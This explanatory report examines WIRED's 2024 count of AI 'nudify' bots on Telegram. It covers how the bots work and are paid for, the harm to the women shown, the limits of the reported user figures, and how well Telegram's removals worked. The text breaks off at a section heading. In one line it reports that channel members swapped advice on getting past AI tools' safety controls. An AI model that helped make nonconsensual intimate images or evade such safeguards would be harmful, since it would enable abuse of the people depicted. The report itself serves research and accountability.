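# WIRED's 2024 investigation of "nudify" bots on Telegram

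## Nudify bots and Telegram before October 2024

A nudify bot is an automated account that takes a photo of a clothed person and offers to return a fake nude or sexual image or video of them. These fakes are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means nude or sexual images, real or synthetic, that are made or shared without the consent of the person shown. On 15 October 2024, the technology magazine WIRED published an investigation by the journalist Matt Burgess into nudify bots on Telegram, a messaging app. VICE's *‘Nudify’ Deepfake Bots on Telegram Are Up to 4 Million Monthly Users* reports that Burgess found at least 50 of them, with more than 4 million monthly users in total. Telegram displays how many accounts used each bot in a month, and the total is the sum of those counts. Nudify software was about five years old by then, and a security firm had warned Telegram about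 one large nudify bot in 2020.

### What the user does, and what comes back

Users upload a photo in what looks like an ordinary chat and receive a picture that they can save or forward. Reporters in South Korea tested a bot in August 2024 with an image generated by ChatGPT, to avoid using a real person's photo. The Korea Daily's *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn in South Korea* reports that the face appeared on a nude body within 30 seconds. The first pictures were free. After that, the bot charged 49 cents a photo, with cryptocurrency payments starting at $4.90. Larger payments bought a higher resolution and removed the watermark. Some bots rewarded users for recruiting new users. Bots usually sell tokens, which are prepaid credits that users spend to make images. Bot owners have sold them under names such as "coins" and "diamonds".

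The nude body in a "nudified" image is a guess based on pictures of other people. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* explains that an early program of this kind located the clothing, covered it by matching skin tone, lighting and shadow, and filled in estimated physical features. Refinery29's *A Gross App Used To 'Undress' Women Has Been Shut Down* (2019) reported that the same program gave a man's photo female genitalia because its makers had designed it only for women.

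A fake body does little to protect the person shown, because acquaintances will recognise their face. Nina Jankowicz, a writer on disinformation, said in BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea A Telegram Network Is Sharing Fake* that a woman could lose her job or face violence from a partner because of a convincing fake. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, spoke of psychological trauma, humiliation and fear. When the victim knows the person who made the image, the damage spreads to her other relationships. Victims "lose trust in their communities", the criminologist Chang Dahye told NPR's Gong (2024) in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*.

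*My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang et al., 2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a further harm that bots add. A victim cannot find out whether the bot's operator processed her photo once, stored it, made more images from it or used it as training data. Even after a court has punished the user who uploaded the photo, she may fear what the operator holds.

### What Telegram supplies

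A Telegram bot is a small program that users operate through a chat. It can take uploads, charge money and send back results. Telegram's current developer guide, *Bots*, lists most of the features a seller of images would want. A bot can be set up without a phone number, sell digital goods and run a referral scheme that pays users for bringing in others. People can find it by searching for its username or opening a link. A Telegram channel is a feed in which only administrators can post, with no limit on the number of subscribers. Telegram also has groups, in which all members can write, and a search function that covers public channels and bots. Pavel Durov, the company's founder and chief executive, has called that search more advanced than those of other messaging apps, according to Kun.uz's *Telegram to disclose IP addresses and phone numbers of users violating* (2024).

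The researcher Henry Ajder has studied deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people) since before the first Telegram bots appeared. In comments to WIRED that VICE reprinted, he described three functions that Telegram combines. Its search helps people find the relevant communities, chats and bots, it hosts the bots that make the pictures, and its chats and channels give users a place to share them and "actually execute the harm". Telegram can therefore intervene at every step, whereas on the open web three different companies might perform these functions and each could blame the other two.

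That argument is strong on responsibility but weaker as an account of what Telegram could achieve alone, because the images come from outside Telegram. A bot connects to its owner's server, and Telegram passes messages between that server and the user. If Telegram deletes the bot, the owner still has the software on the server and can attach it to a new account. Some users also find bots outside the app, as happened with the 2020 bot.

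### From DeepNude to the bot of 2020

DeepNude, the program that the BBC and Refinery29 described, appeared on 23 June 2019 as an app for Windows and Linux. The paid version cost $50, and a free one put large watermarks on its output. An article on the technology site Motherboard brought it many visitors and heavy criticism, and its makers withdrew it on 28 June, after five days and 95,000 downloads. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote, and they promised that no other version would follow. Three weeks later they sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. Other programmers reverse engineered the software, and improved copies spread through open-source repositories and file-sharing sites. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020), a report for Sensity, an Amsterdam security firm that tracks deepfakes, describes these later events.

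Their report was about a nudify bot that opened on Telegram on 11 July 2019, thirteen days after DeepNude went offline. The bot probably ran on an open-source version of DeepNude's software. DeepNude had required a computer, ideally one with a graphics processor, but the bot did the computing on its owner's servers, so people could use it from a phone. This looks like an early case of displacement, in which an activity moves to another account or service after a takedown instead of declining overall. A takedown is the removal of a bot, channel, site or image by the company that hosts it, although in this case DeepNude's makers withdrew the product themselves. Nobody measured how many of DeepNude's users moved to the bot.

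The bot was free to use, but users could pay 100 roubles, about $1.50, for twelve "premium coins" that let them skip the queue and receive images without a watermark. By the end of July 2020, the seven channels around the bot had 103,585 members, counting people once for each channel they joined. The largest channel had 45,615. Elsewhere, the same report gives the membership as about 101,080 and doesn't explain the difference. In a poll that more than 7,200 users answered, 70% said they were in Russia or another former Soviet country. Another poll showed that many had come to the bot through VK, Russia's largest social network, where Sensity found more than 380 pages devoted to making and sharing explicit deepfakes.

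Sensity's best-known figure, 104,852 women, is actually a count of the "stripped" photos that users had posted in the two most active channels by the end of July 2020. The number of women could be lower, if some appeared more than once, but it is probably far higher, because the count leaves out images that users kept or shared privately. BuzzFeed News, citing the same researchers, reported that users had uploaded photos of more than 680,000 women to the bot. A small number of the publicly posted images appeared to show minors.

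Sensity passed its findings to Telegram, VK and the police, and had heard nothing from either company when it published in October 2020. Italy's data protection authority then opened an investigation into Telegram, according to an update in Sensity's summary of *Automating Image Abuse* (2020). Telegram's response was partial. In November, the technology magazine Input reported that people who tried to open the bot directly saw a generic notice that the app could not display it, but that the bot kept running and could still be reached on Android phones and in Telegram's Mac app. Apple blocked it on iPhones. The bot's owner wiped a public gallery of images, and the groups that had advertised the bot went mostly quiet. Publicity may have contributed to this as much as the block did. The drop in visible activity is weak evidence of how many people were still uploading photos.

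### Who the targets are

The 2020 bot worked only on pictures of women. In a poll on its main channel, 70% of respondents said they used it on private individuals and 16% on celebrities. The poll relied on voluntary self-reports, but Sensity also examined the shared images and found that most of the originals seemed to come from social media pages or private messages. The bot needed only one photo, so any woman with a profile picture could become a target.

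A much larger body of material comes from 4chan, an anonymous message board. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 3,661 discussion threads over 41 days in early 2026 from a section where users ask one another for sexual images. They used automated classifiers to identify 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos of real people. The person shown was not a celebrity in 55.8% of all these items and in 60.3% of the videos. They defined celebrity broadly, including any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform.

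The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because the classifier that separated celebrities from others was right on 88 of 100 test images, and its 12% error rate is larger than the margin by which non-celebrities formed the majority. However, the figure is a share of items, and non-celebrities would probably make up a larger share of the people depicted, since fifty celebrities accounted for 38% of all the celebrity material while most non-celebrities appeared in only a few items each.

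Cui and colleagues compare their result with a share of 4.7% in earlier work and conclude that the practice has shifted from public figures to people in users' own circles. Part of the difference arises because earlier studies concentrated on places such as MrDeepFakes, a now-closed site that allowed only celebrity targets. Private individuals were already the main target on Telegram in Sensity's poll, which opened in July 2019.

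It is unclear how well findings about 4chan apply to Telegram. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros and Butler, 2026) compared 4chan with Reddit and found that the more technically skilled makers gather on 4chan. Bot users need no skill, so they have more in common with the 4chan users who request images than with those who produce them. Among the requests, non-celebrities outnumbered celebrities nearly three to one, which is close to what the Telegram users had told Sensity's researchers.

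### South Korea and France, autumn 2024

The scale of this became a national scandal in South Korea. From May 2024 the press reported on networks of Telegram chat rooms in which men and boys made and traded sexual deepfakes of women they knew. *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that a graduate of Seoul National University allegedly worked with three other men, and that the authorities had by then identified 61 victims, 12 of them alumni of his university. It also mentions a Telegram channel with more than 220,000 members and a built-in program that turned a photo into a nude. According to Cha and colleagues, the bot took five to seven seconds per picture, gave a few away free, and then charged in "diamonds", which users could buy or earn by inviting others.

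Media reports said there were victims, including pupils and teachers, at more than 500 schools. Police figures were much lower, with 297 cases reported in the first seven months of 2024, compared with 180 in all of 2023. Of the 178 suspects police booked in those months, 74% were aged 10 to 19. Neither the school count nor the police count is a good measure of the total, because victims often didn't know an image existed and many of the rooms were invitation-only. Gong also pointed to a gap in the law at the time, which covered fakes made "for the purpose of dissemination". A user who had a bot make an image and kept it to himself may therefore have committed no offence.

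On 2 September the head of South Korea's National Office of Investigation, Woo Jong-soo, said Seoul police had begun a preliminary inquiry into Telegram as a company, on suspicion of abetting these crimes. No South Korean police force had investigated the company before. The Korea Times (2024) reported Woo as saying that they were doing "as France has done". A day later the country's media regulator announced Telegram had removed 25 items at its request and had apologised. DW's *South Korea* (2024) reported this under a headline saying Telegram had apologised for deepfake porn, but The Independent quoted narrower wording, in which the company apologised "if there had been any misunderstanding" between itself and the regulator.

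The French case Woo had in mind was against Durov. French authorities arrested him at Le Bourget airport, outside Paris, on 24 August 2024 and indicted him four days later on charges of failing to act against criminals who used the app. He stayed out of prison but, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *South Korea Police Investigates Telegram Over Deepfake Porn*, had to pay a €5 million deposit, report to a police station twice a week and remain in France.

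On 23 September, Durov told the 13 million subscribers of his channel that people had abused Telegram's search "to sell illegal goods". He wrote that moderators using AI had spent weeks removing problematic content from search and that it was now "much safer", according to The Star's *Telegram’s Pavel Durov announces new crackdown on illegal content* (2024). WIRED published its count of nudify bots 22 days later.

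## How WIRED counted the bots, and what the numbers mean

WIRED reviewed Telegram communities that circulate explicit nonconsensual material and listed the nudify bots it found there. According to Deccan Herald's *Seven years on, the explicit deepfake business is still thriving on Telegram*, it found at least 50 bots with more than 4 million monthly users combined. Two bots displayed more than 400,000 monthly users each, and another 14 displayed more than 100,000 each. Almost all required users to buy tokens. WIRED also found at least 25 Telegram channels that supported the bots and had more than 3 million members combined. It looked only at English-language bots and warned that these could be a fraction of the bots on Telegram.

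Some bots claimed to remove clothes from a photo, and others to show the person in various sexual acts. Republic World's *Telegram issue* adds that some asked for several photos and trained an AI model on them. Many bots were easy to recognise because their names referred to nudity or undressing, but others kept explicit material out of the name and the opening page. *Telegram's Other Big Problem Has Nothing to Do With Russia* (García, 2024) reports that some bots didn't advertise undressing at all and linked to bots that did. The channels announced new features, sold tokens and posted links to new bots in case Telegram removed the old ones.

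Some bots had terms of use that prohibited uploading photos of people without their consent. WIRED saw "little or no enforcement" of these rules.

### From 50 bots to 4 million monthly users

WIRED found the bots, read the monthly user count Telegram displayed for each, and added the counts to get its total. Each step can introduce errors, some of which would make the total too high and others too low.

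WIRED's search almost certainly missed some bots. A bot with an innocuous name is hard to find by keyword, and one shared only in private groups may never appear in a public search. The restriction to English probably matters more. The 2020 bot seems to have drawn most of its users from the former Soviet Union, and one Korean channel had more than 220,000 members. A search in English would have missed much of that activity, although people outside English-speaking countries can also use English-language bots.

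The number of bots may also be higher than the number of businesses behind them. Jarvis, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, describes a June 2026 investigation by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research organisation. Apparently separate bots had the same menus, price tiers and error messages, which may mean that several sellers bought their images from one supplier. If that was already common in 2024, fewer than 50 companies were behind WIRED's 50 bots, though the number of users would be unaffected.

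The displayed figure is also an unreliable measure of how many people made images. Telegram's *user*, a reference page for developers, defines it as the "Monthly Active Users (MAU) of this bot". Docs.rs' *UserTypeBot*, the documentation for a programming library, calls it the number of "recently active users". Neither explains what an account must do to count as active. A journalist, a police officer or a curious person who opens a bot, sees the price and leaves may therefore count as much as someone who makes a hundred images. This makes the total too high as a count of people who made images. A smaller error lowers the total. Telegram notes that the figure "may be absent for small bots", and a sum of displayed figures leaves out the users of any bot without one.

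Any small bots that WIRED missed would not add much to the total, because use was concentrated in the large ones. The two largest had at least 800,000 monthly users between them and the next 14 had at least 1.4 million, so these 16 account for at least 2.2 million of the 4 million. If the total was only slightly above 4 million, the other 34 averaged at most about 53,000 each. Another bot of that size would raise the total by just over 1%, but a single large bot in another language could raise it by 10%.

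### How many people that could be

Adding the figures together, the last step, creates the largest uncertainty, because an account that used five bots in a month is counted five times. The total of 4 million monthly users would mean 2 million accounts if the average user used two of the bots, or 1 million if the average was four.

The average account cannot have used much more than ten bots, because the largest bot alone had more than 400,000 users. The published figures therefore allow anything from about 400,000 accounts, if nearly everyone who used a smaller bot also used the largest one, to about 4 million, if nobody used more than one. The true number is very unlikely to be at either end, but no public data shows where in between it falls, though Telegram could work it out because it runs the counters.

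The bots' user counts probably overlap a lot. Bots linked to other bots, and a user who followed a link could be counted twice after making a single image. Republic World reports that Telegram showed people who opened one of the channels a list of "similar channels". Free samples probably added to the overlap, because someone who has used up the free credit in one bot can go to the next without paying. Several of the bots that Jarvis examined gave new users enough credit to try a feature, and bots in South Korea were already giving away a few pictures in 2024.

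The same user can also open a second Telegram account and collect the free credit again. Bots that reward users for recruiting others make this more attractive, since users can recruit themselves. The number of people may be lower than the number of accounts. Friends who share one account would have the opposite effect, but this is probably rarer.

The count of 3 million channel members has the same problem, and outsiders cannot solve it because only a channel's administrator can see the list of subscribers, according to *The Conspiracy Money Machine* (2023), a study of conspiracy channels on Telegram. The 3 million also can't be added to the 4 million, because many subscribers presumably used the bots that the channels promoted. The two numbers measure different things as well, since a subscriber is counted until he leaves the channel, even if he never opens it again, whereas a monthly user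 has to have been active recently.

Telegram said in mid-2024 that it had 950 million monthly users, in an announcement reproduced by TGStat, a Telegram analytics site. Four million accounts would be about one in 240 of those users, and 1 million would be one in 950. Even the lower estimate is a very large number of people looking for this service, and WIRED counted only bots in English.

The total can't be converted into a number of images or victims, because one user may make no images and another may make hundreds, of one woman or of many. The 2020 figures show how unreliable a conversion would be. The channels around that bot had about one publicly posted image per member, but the researchers estimated that users had uploaded photos of 680,000 women, which is more than six per member. For 4 million monthly users, these ratios would give 4 million images or 26 million women, and there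 is no reason to trust either number.

### What the headlines did with the figure

The OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists coverage of the story by eleven other outlets between 15 and 17 October. Much of the coverage gave the total correctly in the text but made a stronger claim in the headline.

The clearest example of a headline that goes further than WIRED's count is Candid.Technology's *50 Telegram bots are serving explicit deepfakes to 4 million people*. The article's text refers to a "combined user base", which is close to what WIRED found. The headline would be right only if nobody had used more than one bot or more than one account, and every user had received an image.

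WIRED's headline, "Millions of People Are Using Abusive AI 'Nudify' Bots on Telegram", is a weaker claim and may well be true. "Millions" means at least 2 million, so the claim holds if the average person was counted no more than twice in the total of monthly users. If people were counted more often than that, the 50 bots WIRED counted had fewer than 2 million users, though bots in other languages might make up the difference.

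*Millions of people are creating nude images of pretty much anyone*, a New York Post article (Kate, 2024), went a step further and described people as creating images with the bots, not just using them. So did the OECD entry, whose summary, labeled on the page as AI-generated, refers to bots "misused by millions to create" deepfake nudes. Republic World made the same change and also turned WIRED's minimums into maximums, reporting "nearly 50" bots and "nearly 4 million users" when WIRED had found at least 50 bots and more than 4 million monthly users.

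*"Nudify" deepfake bots remove clothes from victims in minutes* (2024), an article by the security company Malwarebytes, notes that there is "no sure way" to find out how many unique users the bots had, a caveat that most of the coverage lacked. Its headline nevertheless says that millions are using them. Jarvis's later wording is the most accurate, since he writes that the bots "claimed" to create explicit images and "collectively displayed" more than 4 million monthly users.

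### How much had use grown since 2020?

Henry Ajder, who co-wrote Sensity's report on the 2020 bot, told WIRED there had been a "significant, orders-of-magnitude increase" in the number of people using and creating such content. Taken literally, "orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold increase.

The roughly 100,000 people counted around the 2020 bot were channel members, and Sensity published no count of monthly users, so the 4 million monthly users of 2024 don't establish fortyfold growth. VICE mixed the units further. It compared the 100,000 women whose images Sensity had found with the bot's membership, remarked that this was "basically one woman per user", and then pointed out that there were now 4 million users, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that there were 4 million victims.

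Channel membership is the only measure available for both 2020 and 2024. Sensity counted 103,585 members across seven channels at the end of July 2020, and WIRED counted more than 3 million across at least 25 channels in October 2024. Both totals count a person once for each channel they joined, so they measure similar things. Total membership grew about 29-fold. The number of channels grew between three- and fourfold, and the average channel grew about eightfold, from roughly 15,000 members to 120,000.

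Even this comparison is rough. Sensity studied the channels around one bot, while WIRED looked for as many bots as it could find. Other bots already existed in 2020 (many of the VK pages that Sensity found claimed to offer one), so some of the apparent growth must come from WIRED's wider search. The 2020 bot's users were also mostly in the former Soviet Union, while WIRED's sample was in English, so the 2024 total leaves out any growth in Russian-language bots.

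Ajder was right that use had grown enormously, but the published counts show about a thirtyfold increase. A hundredfold increase would have required more than 10 million channel members in 2024. He may have had other evidence, since he had followed the subject for years and was speaking about people who create this content in general. Still, WIRED's figures don't establish his stronger claim.

### What a bot's advertising proves

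WIRED identified the bots by what they claimed to do. Deccan Herald quoted one that promised to change the face or clothes in a photo however the user wanted. Some coverage repeated such promises as fact. BGR's *People Are Using AI Bots To Create Nude Images Of Almost Anyone*, for example, reported that the bots let users make nude photos of almost anyone from an uploaded photo "or even a prompt".

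Some of the bots may have delivered nothing. García wrote that whether they worked or were a scam was "another story", and Malwarebytes reported that criminals were running bots that didn't function or that returned poor images. A fraudulent bot can still have many monthly users because people have to open it to find out that it doesn't work. These users wanted a fake nude of someone and didn't get one, so counting them is reasonable when measuring demand but would overstate the amount of abuse.

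The technology worked and was cheap by 2024, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the bots were mostly fake. The bot that reporters tested in South Korea returned a nude image, and the 2020 bot had plainly worked for its users. But it is unknown how many of WIRED's 50 bots used the technology, or how well.

Advertising is another kind of useful evidence. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) recorded the features that 20 nudify websites advertised, without testing any of the sites. They argue that advertised features reveal what customers expect, and that if a site can't yet provide a feature its customers want, a later site probably will. Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women, and half let users place the person in a sexual act. WIRED's findings similarly suggest that, whatever the bots could do, their owners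 thought offering to undress women without their consent would attract paying customers.

### Questions to ask of any such count

The first thing to check in a count of this market is the unit, which may be accounts, visits, channel members, images or victims. Headlines often treat these as interchangeable. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of nudify websites by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reports both visits and unique visitors, and one visitor can make many visits. Its traffic figures are estimates from a commercial model, and ISD advises readers to treat them as indications of scale. Telegram's displayed figures are more direct in that they come from the company that hosts the bots' accounts.

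A total that combines several services can count the same person more than once unless someone has removed the overlap. This happens even when each service counts "unique" visitors, because a person who visits ten sites is a unique visitor to each and is included ten times in the sum.

A count's language determines which part of the market it covers, so counts in two languages may describe almost entirely different users. The date also matters because services come and go quickly. Gibson and colleagues found 24 websites, but four were offline by the time they collected their final data in July 2024. WIRED's total covers roughly one month in autumn 2024. Multiplying it by twelve would not give the number of users in a year, because many of the same accounts return each month.

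It also matters whether the researchers avoided making or advertising abuse. Gibson and colleagues uploaded no photos, even of themselves, because they didn't think it was ethical to give anyone's image to operators who might misuse it. ISD's researchers ruled out even pictures of non-human subjects because these could help train the operators' models, and they didn't want to pay the operators. Sensity, Gibson and colleagues, and Jarvis withheld the names of the services they studied to avoid sending them new customers.

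Researchers who follow these rules can't tell whether a service works, because they never use it. The Korean reporters reduced the risk by using a synthetic face, although ISD's rules would exclude that too. This limitation matters little for a count like WIRED's, because testing a few bots would have shown whether those bots worked, but not how many people the 4 million monthly users represented.

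## What Telegram removed, and what investigators found afterwards

Telegram removed 75 bots and channels after WIRED asked about them, according to Candid.Technology. WIRED had found at least 50 bots and at least 25 channels, so this was probably everything on its list. García also wrote that Telegram had removed the bots and channels WIRED reported, but he said this happened after the article came out. Neither account quotes an explanation from the company. Candid.Technology added that new bots quickly appeared but didn't say how many, so it is impossible to tell how far the removal reduced use.

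### What the rules prohibit

Telegram's *Terms of Service* prohibit posting "illegal pornographic content" on publicly viewable channels and bots, as well as activities that most countries treat as illegal. The list of prohibitions doesn't mention deepfakes or consent. A fake nude of an adult therefore seems to break the pornography rule only where it is illegal, and the list doesn't specify whose law applies. It is also unclear whether a picture a bot sends to one user counts as "publicly viewable".

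Telegram's terms for bot developers go further. A bot must not help to spread media "belonging to unconsenting third parties" or sell "questionable goods and services", and its owner must not try to get around moderation. Telegram can delete the bot, the owner's account or both. A nudify bot breaks these rules on any ordinary reading, although an owner could quibble about whether a generated picture "belongs" to the woman it shows. But under the same terms, Telegram "is not obligated" to moderate what bots host. Users also agree, under the separate *Terms of Service for Bots*, to direct any legal claim at the bot's operator instead of Telegram.

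Telegram can change its terms at any time, so this recent wording doesn't prove what they said in October 2024. The company's public statements have since been more explicit than its general terms. Telegram says it bans deepfake pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Millions use Telegram to create AI deepfake nudes as digital abuse escalates*. In April 2026 it told the news agency AFP that its terms "strictly" forbid sharing nonconsensual intimate images, including pornographic deepfakes, according to The Star's *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram*.

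### Moderation after Durov's arrest

Telegram began blocking many more groups and channels at the end of August 2024, within days of Durov's arrest and about seven weeks before WIRED's article. According to heise online's *Telegram blocks one million groups and channels per month*, a chart on the company's moderation page shows more than 200,000 blocks on some days. The timing makes the arrest a much more likely cause than anything WIRED did. National Daily reported that Telegram blocked 15.4 million groups and channels in 2024. For 2025, *Telegram blocked over 44 million groups and channels in 2025* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) gives a total of 44,085,169, while *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don’t use Telegram* (Ancell, 2026) gives 43.5 million.

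The total almost tripled by either count, but it covers groups and channels, not bots. It therefore doesn't measure how many nudify bots, if any, Telegram deleted in 2025.

In September 2024, Telegram also announced that it would disclose the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules when authorities made valid legal requests. It handed over data on 22,777 users in the first three months of 2025, up from 5,826 in the same months of 2024, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. These figures cover requests about all crimes, so they don't show how many requests concerned NCII.

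In December 2024 Telegram joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. According to Fortune (2024), a Telegram spokesman said the charity's datasets and tools would "strengthen the mechanisms" that protect its public platform. The IWF stores digital fingerprints of images it has assessed, and platforms can use them to recognise the same image when someone posts it again. A newly made image has no stored fingerprint, so this helps to stop known images from circulating but does not stop bots from making more.

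Telegram also seems to respond better to reports of child abuse material than to reports of images of adults. The charity IWF said Telegram removed the child abuse imagery it reported. NCOSE's *Where Privacy Shields Predators* quotes the manager of Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which supports adults, as saying Telegram had been "unresponsive" to the helpline's reports. NCOSE is an American campaign group that wants Telegram shut down, so it had a strong motive to pick the most damaging examples, but the comment is the helpline's own.

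### Counts from 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 one bot gained 115,016 users within a few weeks. Only 16 of the bots on WIRED's list had displayed more than 100,000. 404 Media's *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos* also reports more than 150,000 monthly users, perhaps because the number kept rising after publication. The bot made a single type of sexual video of real women, using a model that the model's developer had released openly the month before. Telegram replied to the reporter only after the article was published, then asked for the bot's name and removed it. The request suggests that Telegram's own systems had not picked out the bot, despite its very large audience and single purpose.

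Later that year the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo searched Telegram for keywords about fake nudes and found 83 bots, of which 33 worked. According to NCOSE, 23 of the working bots could produce sexual images of children. The 50 that didn't work don't show how many bots Telegram removed, because a bot can also stop working when its owner abandons or breaks it. NCOSE also quotes an academic study that put 1,539 bots, 5% of its sample, in a category of questionable services "such as AI non-consensual deepfakes". The category may include other services, but even if only half of those bots were nudify bots, the lists that journalists and campaigners have compiled cover a small part of the market.

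WIRED counted again in January 2026 and found more than 1.4 million accounts signed up to 39 deepfake bots and channels, according to Indicator, a newsletter about digital deception. The same month, the Guardian identified at least 150 Telegram channels that carried AI-made nudes of celebrities, influencers and ordinary women, often for payment. Members also swapped advice on getting past the safety controls of AI tools. Anne Craanen, a researcher at ISD, told the newspaper that boasting to other men was an important part of the practice, according to ISD's *Telegram channels a key part of nonconsensual imagery ecosystem* (2026).

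The most detailed study covers real as well as synthetic images. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies algorithms, followed eight Italian and eight Spanish groups and channels from 22 December 2025 to 10 February 2026. Its report, *Harassment As Infrastructure*, came out in April and analyses 2,788,751 messages and 82,723 media files. The researchers found the communities through keyword searches on Telegram, Google and Reddit, then followed links from one to the next. They recorded a fingerprint of each file but never downloaded the images. The sample isn't representative, and the researchers found larger Spanish communities after they stopped collecting data.

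Members advertised and asked for nudify bots more often than any other service. Many links looked like outside websites but opened something on Telegram. Half of these led to "AI girlfriend" bots and 19% led to nudify bots. One web page always held the newest link to a bot so that users could find the bot again after a ban.

The study also measured how many senders were active in more than one community, an overlap that outsiders can't measure for bots. The researchers gave each sender a scrambled identifier, which let them recognise the same account in several groups. The active senders in each community add up to about 39,000, but there were only 24,671 different accounts, so the average sender was active in about 1.6 of the 16 communities. The overlap among bot users may be higher or lower.

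Press coverage of the study again confused the units. Desmarais (2026), in *Telegram hosts vast organised abuse networks in Spain and Italy, report finds*, wrote that the content had reached about 52,000 people. That number is the combined membership of the largest Italian and largest Spanish groups. It leaves out the other 14 communities and counts anyone who belonged to both groups twice.

Bots were still easy to find later in 2026. In June, Jarvis found one that displayed almost 60,000 monthly users. In September, the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar identified 36 bots that could make nude images and videos of real people, including one that offered 165 video scenarios. It reported all 36 to Telegram for breaking the platform's terms and Danish criminal law, according to B.T.'s *Chatbots på Telegram kan lave seksuelt materiale med få klik* (2026).

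### Why 4 million and 1.4 million don't show a decline

WIRED's two totals, 4 million in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2026, count different things, so they don't show a fall of almost two-thirds. The 2024 figure adds up the monthly users of at least 50 bots and excludes the 3 million channel members, whom WIRED counted separately. The 2026 figure combines bots with channels and counts accounts that had signed up, which may include inactive ones.

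The samples also differ, because Telegram had deleted the bots on the first list. The second list therefore had to consist largely of other bots or of replacements still rebuilding their audiences. If takedowns scatter users across many small bots, a list of 39 will capture fewer users even when the total hasn't changed. Users may also have left Telegram for other services. In the same week as WIRED's second count, Indicator reported that the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, had found almost 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores.

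These findings don't prove that use stayed level. Fewer people may have used Telegram's nudify bots in 2025 than in early 2024 because Telegram moderated more strictly. To find out, someone would have to repeat the same search in the same languages at regular intervals and record the same displayed figure each time.

### How well the takedowns worked

How much a takedown achieved depends on what share of the reported accounts disappeared, how quickly they disappeared, whether Telegram acted before a journalist contacted it, and whether replacements appeared. The published cases include only part of this information.

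| Case | Investigators identified | Telegram removed | Trigger | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, October 2024 | At least 75 bots and channels | 75 | Press inquiry or article | Yes, number unknown |
| 404 Media, spring 2025 | 1 bot | 1 | Article | Unknown |
| AI Forensics, winter 2025–26 | 16 groups and channels | "Several" | Unknown | Same names, within hours |
| Digitalt Ansvar, September 2026 | 36 bots | 6 during the study | Unknown | Unknown |

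Telegram's record looks best in the two cases where a news organisation named specific accounts, and it removed all or nearly all of them. This shows that Telegram can delete a bot when it wants to, but it is poor evidence of how it handles bots that no reporter has named.

B.T. reports that six of the 36 bots in the Danish investigation (17%) disappeared while it was under way, and that Digitalt Ansvar complained only afterwards. The 17% therefore doesn't measure Telegram's response to the organisation's complaints. Telegram may have found those six bots itself or acted on someone else's report. The fate of the other 30 would show how Telegram handles reports from the public.

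The removals had little effect in the Italian and Spanish case. Telegram closed several of the groups, some more than once, but they reopened under the same names a few hours later. Someone who checked only the old link the day after a closure would have wrongly concluded that the removal had worked. AI Forensics told AFP that all the groups were active when it wrote its report, according to The Star.

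Some bots' names fit the same pattern. Jarvis saw names that ended in consecutive numbers in the thirties and took this as a sign that Telegram had deleted the earlier ones. But an owner could also set up numbered spares in advance, so the numbers are not an exact count of takedowns. It is still unknown how many users follow a bot to its replacement, but a study of 339 cybercrime channels on Telegram, which NCOSE quotes, found that they moved to new channels after takedowns "with minimal subscriber loss".

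### Detection before anyone complains

Critics want Telegram to look for these bots itself. Jarvis proposes searching for phrases that recur in bot names, menus and promotional posts, and treating a relaunched bot as part of an existing case. He also wants a separate reporting category for nudify bots, so that complaints about them don't get lost among general pornography reports. AI Forensics asks the EU to require proactive moderation of public and semi-public channels and the removal of non-consensual intimate imagery within 24 hours of a verified report. For encrypted private chats, it would require only monitoring metadata for warning signs and providing good reporting tools. *Networks of Abuse, No Accountability* (AI Forensics, 2026) describes how, two weeks after publishing its study, the group joined more than 80 organisations and experts in calling on the European Commission to ban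 nudify bots on Telegram.

Meeting this demand would take little technical work for bots that advertise openly. Núcleo found 83 by searching for keywords, and Telegram can run the same searches with far better access. Owners would respond by choosing innocuous names, but that would also make the bots harder for new customers to recognise.

Telegram says it already does this work. It told Desmarais that groups sharing NCII "must rely on other platforms to grow" because Telegram proactively moderates its search and has no algorithms that promote content. It also said its systems prevent mass distribution better than those of the large platforms that face the EU's strictest rules. Neither Desmarais nor The Star reports any figures to support that comparison.

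The first claim has some support, since AI Forensics traced several of the groups' links to Reddit. But the researchers also searched for communities on Telegram itself, and 39% of the links that members shared led back to Telegram. More than a third of those links opened bots. The groups were therefore directing users to each other inside the app, without help from a promotion algorithm or another platform. Telegram's argument also concerns how widely images spread, but a user who makes a fake nude of a colleague harms her even without sharing it.

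Telegram's main figure, reported by Digital Watch, is that its moderators removed nearly a million offending posts in 2025. It doesn't show how many were deepfakes of adults, how many were copies of the same image, how long they had been online or how many more stayed up, and it doesn't include a count of bots. The figure is close to another that Telegram published. According to Hüseynzadə, 952,318 of the groups and channels it blocked that year concerned child sexual abuse material. This may be a coincidence, and neither outlet connects the two figures. If they are the same number, the total that Telegram offers as evidence of its action on deepfakes is a count of groups and channels, and it excludes deepfakes of adults.

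## Acting on the business behind the bots

When Telegram deletes a nudify bot, the owner loses an account but can keep almost everything else. In a June 2026 investigation for the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), Jarvis traced the parts of the business that often survive: the audience, payments, referral scheme, backup website and the service that makes the images.

### Why a removed bot returns

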